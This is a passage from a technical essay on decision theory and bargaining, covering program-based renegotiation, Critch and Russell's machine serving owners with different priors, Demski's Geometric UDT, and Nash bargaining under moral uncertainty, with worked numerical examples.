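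In Oesterheld and Conitzer's setting, people send representatives to play for them and can change the representatives' instructions. Suppose two representatives are playing Chicken. They are told to choose as they would have anyway, but if both choose to go straight, they stop the cars and each person gets 1 instead of the −10 from a crash. All other outcomes stay the same, so both people are at least as well off as before, and much better off if there would have been a crash.

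The improvement is safe only if the representatives choose as before, treating the imitation crash as though it were as bad as the real one. If they respond to the milder penalty, going straight is never worse than swerving. It yields 4 instead of 3 if the other swerves, and both choices yield 1 if the other goes straight. Both may then go straight every time and get 1 each, compared with about 2.83 each in the randomised equilibrium of the original game.

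DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied in 2024 whether players who maximise expected utility would adopt such improvements on their own. In their model, the players submit programs that can read each other. Each program makes its usual demand, but if the demands would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs can renegotiate to one that is better for both players. Under certain conditions on the players' beliefs, each prefers to submit a program that can renegotiate. Roughly, a player must not expect others to demand more because its program would renegotiate. Clippy does not take part because it has this same worry.

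Under similar conditions, each player also prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least as far as the point where it gets its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In Chicken, this payoff is 1, which a driver gets by swerving while the other goes straight. Two drivers who would have crashed can therefore each count on at least 1. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this. Both drivers would still have done better if both had swerved, for 3 each, and the method does not determine which driver should get 4 if only one swerves.

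## Bargaining between the hypotheses of one agent

The bargainers so far have been separate people or programs. A single agent can face a similar problem when its prior contains several hypotheses that favour different policies, because it can follow only one. *Geometric UDT*, which Demski proposed in 2025, chooses the policy by Nash bargaining between the hypotheses. The mathematics resembles that of the older question of how one machine should act for several owners who disagree about the world.

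### One machine for owners who disagree

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each owner gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives them 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each owner expects

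0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

The second policy is in effect a bet on the colour, which both owners expect to win.

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem covers owners who have the same beliefs. Every policy that is Pareto-efficient for such owners maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights never change. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet on the cake. If Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If her share is above two thirds, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below one third, Bob does. The colour makes no difference because it doesn't affect how much either owner enjoys the cake.

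Critch and Russell prove that when the owners' priors differ, a Pareto-efficient machine has to change the weights as it observes the world. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the weights at the start. After observations *o*, the machine takes the action that maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(*o*) × E₁ + *w*₂ × P₂(*o*) × E₂.

Here P₁(*o*) is the probability that the first owner's prior gave to those observations, given what the machine did, and E₁ is the action's expected utility under this owner's updated beliefs. Suppose the weights start equal, and Alice gave a probability of 0.9 to what happened while Bob gave it 0.3. The weights are then 3 to 1 in Alice's favour. After another observation with the same probabilities, they are 9 to 1. Owners with the same beliefs always give the observations the same probability, so the ratio does not change, as Harsanyi's theorem requires.

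The robot gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is more than twice Bob's, so a ratio of 3 to 1 is enough. If Alice were only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob only 60 per cent sure of green, the ratio would be 1.5 to 1 and the robot would split the cake whatever its colour. Both owners would prefer this, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

The proof uses an imaginary decision-maker who believes that a weighted coin flip has settled which of two hypotheses is true. Either the world works as Alice believes and her utility is the one to pursue, or it works as Bob believes and his is. A policy is Pareto-efficient for the owners exactly when it is best for such a decision-maker, for some weighting of the coin. Conditioning on the observations changes the probability of each side of the coin, and these probabilities are the shifting weights. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*,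 an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) remarks that this conflates what is true with what is worth pursuing. He suggests that a person who reasoned this way might feel they had answered a moral question by observing the world.

The theorem doesn't set the starting weights. A policy that serves Alice alone is Pareto-efficient, but Bob would never agree to it. Critch points out that a satisfactory method must also consider what each owner would get without an agreement, and that owners may exaggerate this to get a larger weight. The owners must also keep the agreement once the bet is settled. If the cake is green, Alice gets nothing and would like to reopen the division, just as an updateful agent would like to keep its $100 after tails.

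### Treating hypotheses as parties

Critch turns two owners into one imaginary decision-maker with two hypotheses, whereas Demski starts with one agent and treats the hypotheses in its prior as parties to a bargain. He does this because of the problem of "nosy" hypotheses, under which puppies or rainbows are valuable even in worlds where the other hypothesis is true. In the earlier example, nosy hypotheses led a UDT machine to make rainbows no matter what it learned about human values.

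One response is to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski objects that human values may well be nosy. Some people might care about patterns in the Game of Life, a mathematical system of cells that follow simple rules, even if nobody ever runs it on a computer. Mathematics also describes many other worlds, so such people could care about what happens in those too. An agent without such values can face the same problem if, for example, Omega simulates another world and creates or destroys puppies in this one depending on the result.

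Demski's procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses.
2. Work out which policy an updateful agent would follow, and its expected utility under each hypothesis. These values are the disagreement point.
3. Choose the policy that maximises the product of the gains over the disagreement point.

If π₀ is the updateful policy and Eᵢ(π) is the expected utility of policy π under hypothesis *i*, the agent maximises

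[E₁(π) − E₁(π₀)] × [E₂(π) − E₂(π₀)] × …

with one factor for each hypothesis. A reader noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule must also exclude any policy that makes a gain negative.

The updateful policy gives a hypothesis more influence as evidence for it accumulates. Demski also allows a randomised version, *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent samples a hypothesis according to its current probability and acts optimally under that hypothesis. In either case, the disagreement point guarantees that an agent that learns that puppies matter won't ignore them.

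In the nosy version of the example, the updateful policy makes puppies in the puppy world and rainbows in the rainbow world. That policy is worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. Always making rainbows is worth nothing under the puppy hypothesis, so the rule excludes it. No bargain is possible, because any policy that is better under one hypothesis is worse under the other.

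A different policy could do better than the updateful one under both hypotheses if puppies and rainbows had diminishing returns. Suppose the value of puppies or rainbows in each world grows with the square root of the share of that world they fill. Filling half of each world with puppies and half with rainbows is then worth about 127 under the puppy hypothesis and 141 under the rainbow hypothesis, both about 41 per cent more than under the updateful policy. Geometric UDT chooses this division.

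### What the name refers to

The proposal takes its name from Garrabrant's *geometric rationality*. Ordinary expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The geometric version raises each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. An even chance of 1 or 9 has an ordinary expected value of 5 and a geometric one of 3. An even chance of 0 or 1,000 has an ordinary expected value of 500 and a geometric one of 0. Someone who maximises the geometric version therefore can't accept an outcome of 0 in one possibility in order to do very well in another. Garrabrant uses geometric expectation to share influence fairly among the members of a group or the parts of one agent, and regards the Nash solution as a case of this method.

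This approach conflicts with *independence*, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom says that if A is better than B, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. Garrabrant rejects it, using the example of a couple deciding where to live. The husband prefers Boston, the wife prefers Atlanta, and they would settle on Boston. But if there is some chance that they will end up in San Francisco, which suits the husband even better, they may decide it is fairer to choose Atlanta if they don't.

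Demski calls the connection with his proposal "a bit weak" because Geometric UDT does not reject the axioms. It uses the product only once, to choose a whole policy. If the chosen policy is Pareto-efficient, it also maximises ordinary expected utility under some set of probabilities, which Demski calls the "fair" prior. He calls the agent's actual probabilities the "honest" prior.

### Large stakes and small returns

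The following figures are an illustration and do not come from Demski's post. An agent gives two hypotheses equal probability. In worlds where hypothesis 1 is true, it can do something that is costly under hypothesis 1 but very valuable under hypothesis 2, and *x* measures how much of this it does. In worlds where hypothesis 2 is true, it can return the favour to an extent *y*. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and the updateful policy sets both to zero. The gains over that policy are

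hypothesis 1: 2*y* − 4*x*

hypothesis 2: 100*x* − *y*.

| Policy | Gain under hypothesis 1 | Gain under hypothesis 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Updateful** (*x* = 0, *y* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **UDT** (*x* = 1, *y* = 1) | −2 | 99 | 48.5 |
| **Geometric UDT** (*x* = 0.255, *y* = 1) | 0.98 | 24.5 | 12.74 |

UDT maximises the sum of the gains, which is 96*x* + *y*, so it sets both numbers to 1. The high value under hypothesis 2 outweighs the loss under hypothesis 1. Geometric UDT also sets *y* to 1, and then maximises

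(2 − 4*x*) × (100*x* − 1),

which is highest at *x* = 0.255.

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski had asked whether an agent could mostly ignore hypotheses that are too "greedy", meaning that they claim too many connections between what the agent does in one world and what happens in another. The example shows how far bargaining achieves this. Replace the 100 with a larger number *K*. UDT still does everything it can for hypothesis 2, while the product is highest at

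*x* = 1/4 + 1/(2*K*).

As *K* grows, *x* falls towards one quarter. Raising the stakes under a hypothesis therefore never makes the agent give it extra consideration. If the agent could do nothing in return that helped under hypothesis 1, so that *y* was always zero, any positive *x* would be a loss under hypothesis 1 and Geometric UDT would leave *x* at zero.

The fair prior weights each hypothesis in inverse proportion to its gain. In this example the weights are 1/0.98 and 1/24.5, or 25 to 1, so the fair prior gives hypothesis 1 a probability of about 96 per cent instead of 50. However, an ordinary UDT agent with this prior would not reliably choose the same policy. Its weighted sum is

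25 × (2*y* − 4*x*) + (100*x* − *y*) = 49*y*,

so every value of *x* is equally good, including the one that leaves hypothesis 1 with a loss of 2. Critch had described the same difficulty for jointly owned machines. If the set of possible outcomes has a straight edge, the weights can pick out the edge but not a point on it. An agent that replaces its honest prior with the fair one may therefore also need to remember which policy the bargaining selected.

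### Are heads and tails two hypotheses?

Geometric UDT requires dividing the prior into hypotheses, and in counterfactual mugging this division determines whether the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the updateful policy is to refuse, which gives a gain of zero under both. Paying would gain $10,000 under heads but cost $100 under tails, so the rule excludes it. If the whole game, including the fair coin, is a single hypothesis, paying has an expected gain of $4,950, so the agent pays.

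Demski had already noted the first difficulty in 2024, writing that the winning branch had nothing to offer the losing one. He imagined that an agreement to pay Omega might be part of a larger bargain. This would be possible if there were a second game with the sides reversed, in which Omega asked for $100 on heads and rewarded willing payers on tails. Agreeing to both games would gain the agent $9,900 under each hypothesis, so it would pay whichever way the coin landed.

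He also calculated what bargaining might recommend if Omega returned five times with the same toss. The agent starts with $500, and he maximised the product of its final wealth if the coin landed heads and its final wealth if it landed tails.

| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
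| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice, which fits the intuition that an agent should pay Omega at first but not forever. But the calculation sets the disagreement point at $0 under both heads and tails. Geometric UDT sets it at the outcome of the updateful policy, which is $500 under both. Compared with that $500, even a single payment is a loss under tails. An agent that treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses therefore never pays, while one that treats the game as a single hypothesis pays every time. The 2025 proposal alone does not produce the compromise of paying only twice.

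The division into hypotheses therefore determines what the agent is updateless about. Within a hypothesis, the agent averages over the possibilities as UDT does, but it does not have to accept a loss under one hypothesis for the sake of a gain under another. Demski had wondered whether the line between ordinary and geometric averaging might also separate the facts an agent should ignore from those it should act on. In geometric UDT the two lines coincide, but the theory does not explain where to draw them.

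Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability, which reduces the effect of how the hypotheses are divided. One way is to raise each hypothesis's gain to the power of its probability. Splitting hypothesis 1 in the earlier example into two identical halves then leaves *x* unchanged, because the halves share the original probability. Without the weights, the split would count that hypothesis's gain twice and lower *x* from 0.255 to about 0.173. But the weights make no difference to Omega's coin, because paying is still a loss under tails.

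### Hypotheses that prevent any bargain

Suppose the agent in the earlier example gives a tiny probability to a third hypothesis, under which everything has the opposite of its value under hypothesis 2. The gain under this hypothesis is *y* − 100*x*. Hypotheses 2 and 3 can both avoid a loss only if *y* equals 100*x*, and both gains are then zero. The agent could set *y* to 1 and *x* to 0.01, which would yield a gain of 1.96 under hypothesis 1 without a loss under the others. But the product of the gains would still be zero, as it is under the updateful policy, so Geometric UDT is indifferent between the two policies.

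Demski acknowledges this flaw and agrees with a commenter that one such pair would spoil the whole bargain. Weighting by probability doesn't help, since zero raised to any positive power is zero. The rule could omit from the product any hypothesis that can't gain, while still protecting it from loss. In the example, the agent would then choose the policy with a gain of 1.96. But it would still have to give up the original bargain, which gains 24.5 under hypothesis 2, because of a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false.

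The problem is worse if the prior is very broad. If every possible set of values has an exact opposite, any policy that is better under one hypothesis is worse under another, so bargaining can't improve on the updateful policy. Demski expects this to be common with machine-learning methods. He suggests that the agent might bargain only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, designed to include human values with very high probability. Hypotheses outside the coalition would lose their protection, so the agent would need a way to decide which it could safely leave out.

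Lizard World is also a problem for Demski's approach, although he meant it to deal with such cases. The lizards reward agents for having an updateful policy on Earth, and that policy is the disagreement point. The lizard hypothesis therefore gets its reward without any agreement, and would lose it under an agreement to pay Omega on Earth. The definition rules out such an agreement however improbable the lizards are, unless the agent could make up for the loss in some other way. Under UDT, the lizards don't affect the decision if their probability is low enough relative to the size of their reward. Bargaining limits the influence of hypotheses that favor leaving the updateful policy, but it also lets any hypothesis under which leaving is harmful block the change.

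### Is the bargain stable?

In the example with *x* and *y*, Geometric UDT has an average gain of 12.74 under the honest prior, while UDT has 48.5. An agent that judged decision theories by this average would switch to UDT. An agent using Geometric UDT has no reason, by its own standard, to switch, because its rule excludes UDT's policy, which loses 2 under hypothesis 1. As with Pettigrew's test, passing this test does not show that the theory is correct.

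The agreement is harder to keep once the agent learns that hypothesis 1 is true. The agent now loses 1.02 by setting *x* to 0.255 and gains nothing in return. If it ran the procedure again with its new beliefs, it would set *x* to zero. To be dynamically consistent, it must either keep to the policy it chose at the start or use the existing agreement as the disagreement point whenever it bargains again. The second method leaves the policy unchanged, because the original agreement is Pareto-efficient. Demski has not supplied a tiling theorem for Geometric UDT, so it is an open question whether such an agent would build successors that keep the agreement.

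One reader saw no reason to give up the higher average. The reader argued that if the machine's two hypotheses both value their favourite thing equally in every world, the machine has no reason to find out which world it is in and should make rainbows everywhere, because they are easier to make. Demski replied that this would be right if people really wanted an even mixture of puppies and rainbows. But if the probabilities express people's ignorance of their own values, always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who turn out to love puppies.

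Demski also claimed that people can know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are. By those values, it is at least as good as the updateful policy, but it can be worse than UDT. If only rainbows matter, UDT's policy of making them everywhere is worth 200, while Geometric UDT gets 100. If only puppies matter, UDT gets 0 and Geometric UDT gets 90. Bargaining improves the worse case but makes the better one less good. In the same reply, Demski came to see the reader's point that the advantage of learning people's values depends on those values not being nosy. He remained interested in other ways to justify the guarantee.

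### Can one hypothesis threaten another?

Threats can change a Nash bargain between people because a party may commit to doing something harmful if the talks fail. A hypothesis can't make such a commitment. The agent calculates the disagreement point from the updateful policy, which includes a harmful act only if that act looks best given what the agent has observed. Merely being able to do harm therefore doesn't give any hypothesis a better disagreement point.

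The choice of disagreement point matters in a similar way for bargaining between moral theories. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) proposes such bargaining as a guide for people who are unsure which theory is right. In one example, a foundation is divided between a theory that counts the welfare of all sentient animals and one that counts only that of humans. The table lists the values of three projects under each theory.

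| Project | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| **Cash for poor communities** | 10 | 10 |
| **Leaflets promoting veganism** | 20 | 0 |
| **Eradicating a disease** | 15 | 9 |

Suppose the foundation considers the theories equally likely and takes the disagreement point to be the worst available result for each. The Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. Then someone applies for funding to inject rats with random chemicals, a project worth −50 under the first theory and 0 under the second. Nobody would fund it, but it lowers the first theory's disagreement value from 10 to −50, which changes the solution to cash for poor communities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this problem by considering only the Pareto-efficient options when finding the worst result. Demski's disagreement point also avoids the problem, because an updateful agent would not choose the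 rat experiments under either theory.

A hypothesis can still benefit from harm that the agent would do for other reasons. In the example with *x* and *y*, returning the favour might mean not doing something that is useful under hypothesis 2 but damaging under hypothesis 1. An agent using geometric UDT would then accept a loss under hypothesis 1 to prevent the damage. The ROSE value allows the same kind of trade.

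These agents may also be vulnerable to extortion by outsiders. Critch warns that his model treats a machine as strictly separate from its environment, so owners who relied on the model might give their machine a policy that is open to extortion by a predictor. Demski's agent can represent such predictors, but may respond to them as an updateful agent would. If the agent treats being threatened and not being threatened as separate hypotheses, refusing to pay a blackmailer is a loss under the hypothesis that it is threatened. The rule therefore excludes a policy of refusal, even when the blackmailer threatens only agents he expects to pay and the policy would have deterred him.

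### Lessons from moral uncertainty

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the Nash solution that raises each theory's gain to the power of the agent's *credence*, or degree of belief, in that theory. They compare it mainly with *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, which averages an act's value across theories, weighted by credence. Unlike averaging, the Nash solution does not require a common scale for the theories' values, because rescaling one theory's values does not change the result. Listing the same theory twice and dividing the credence between the copies does not change the result either.

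Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the disagreement point is difficult to choose, since moral theories don't negotiate and there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The options they consider include the worst result for each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery that picks each theory with probability equal to the agent's credence in it and follows the chosen theory's advice. The lottery is close to Demski's suggestion of Thompson sampling.

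Their most serious objection is that the result depends on how many decisions the agent considers together. In one example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory, which disagree about both choices. Under the utilitarian theory, the choice about money is much more important than the choice about killing, and under the common-sense theory the reverse is true. The first number in each pair is the utilitarian value.

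| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduce extinction risk** | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| **Help homeless people** | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which gives each theory an average of zero. If she considers the choices together, she can reduce extinction risk and let the two die, which gives each theory 9. An agent would need to consider all its decisions at once to be sure of finding every such agreement, which nobody can do in practice. The same problem affects counterfactual mugging, where an agent that treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses refuses a single game but accepts two games together if the roles of heads and tails are swapped in the second.

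Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also examine how bargaining spreads its benefits. People who can't decide between a charity for the poor and one for animals often want to divide their money between them, and the Nash solution can recommend this where averaging would recommend giving everything to one. But if each theory's values are proportional to the money spent, a suitably weighted coin toss that decides where all the money goes satisfies the solution equally well. Most people who want to divide the money would probably not accept the toss as a substitute.

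Demski's guarantee, which concerns expected utility, has the same weakness. In the nosy example, the machine could toss a fair coin at the outset and fill both worlds with puppies on heads or rainbows on tails. This is worth 0.5 × 180 = 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 0.5 × 200 = 100 under the rainbow hypothesis, exactly as much as learning what people value. Geometric UDT is therefore indifferent between learning people's values and a coin toss that has an even chance of ignoring them completely. Breaking ties in favor of the updateful policy would avoid the toss here, but the tie-breaking rule would then determine the choice, not the product.

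Bargaining handles *fanaticism* better than averaging does. Fanaticism occurs when a theory with very low credence controls the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so under averaging, someone who thinks it very unlikely that insects can suffer might still have to devote nearly all their time and money to helping them. If there are two options and the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory, bargaining gives a one per cent chance to an option favoured only by a theory with one per cent credence, however high the stakes are under that theory.

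This protection also depends on the disagreement point. If that point is far below the likely theory's worst option but equal to the unlikely theory's worst option, the unlikely theory can get its way completely, because failing to agree would be so much worse for the likely one. With credences of 99 and one per cent, this happens if the likely theory would lose more than 99 times as much in going from giving way to no agreement as in going from getting its way to giving way. In Geometric UDT, a probable hypothesis would be in the likely theory's position if the updateful policy was disastrous under it but only mildly bad under an improbable hypothesis.

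Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a rival method that divides the agent's resources among moral theories in proportion to its credence in them and allows trades between them. Demski's hypotheses likewise start with the influence an updateful agent would give them and bargain from there. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that Nash bargaining is worse than at least one version of averaging. They think the best reason to resist this conclusion is the danger of fanaticism, which also led Demski to consider bargaining between hypotheses.
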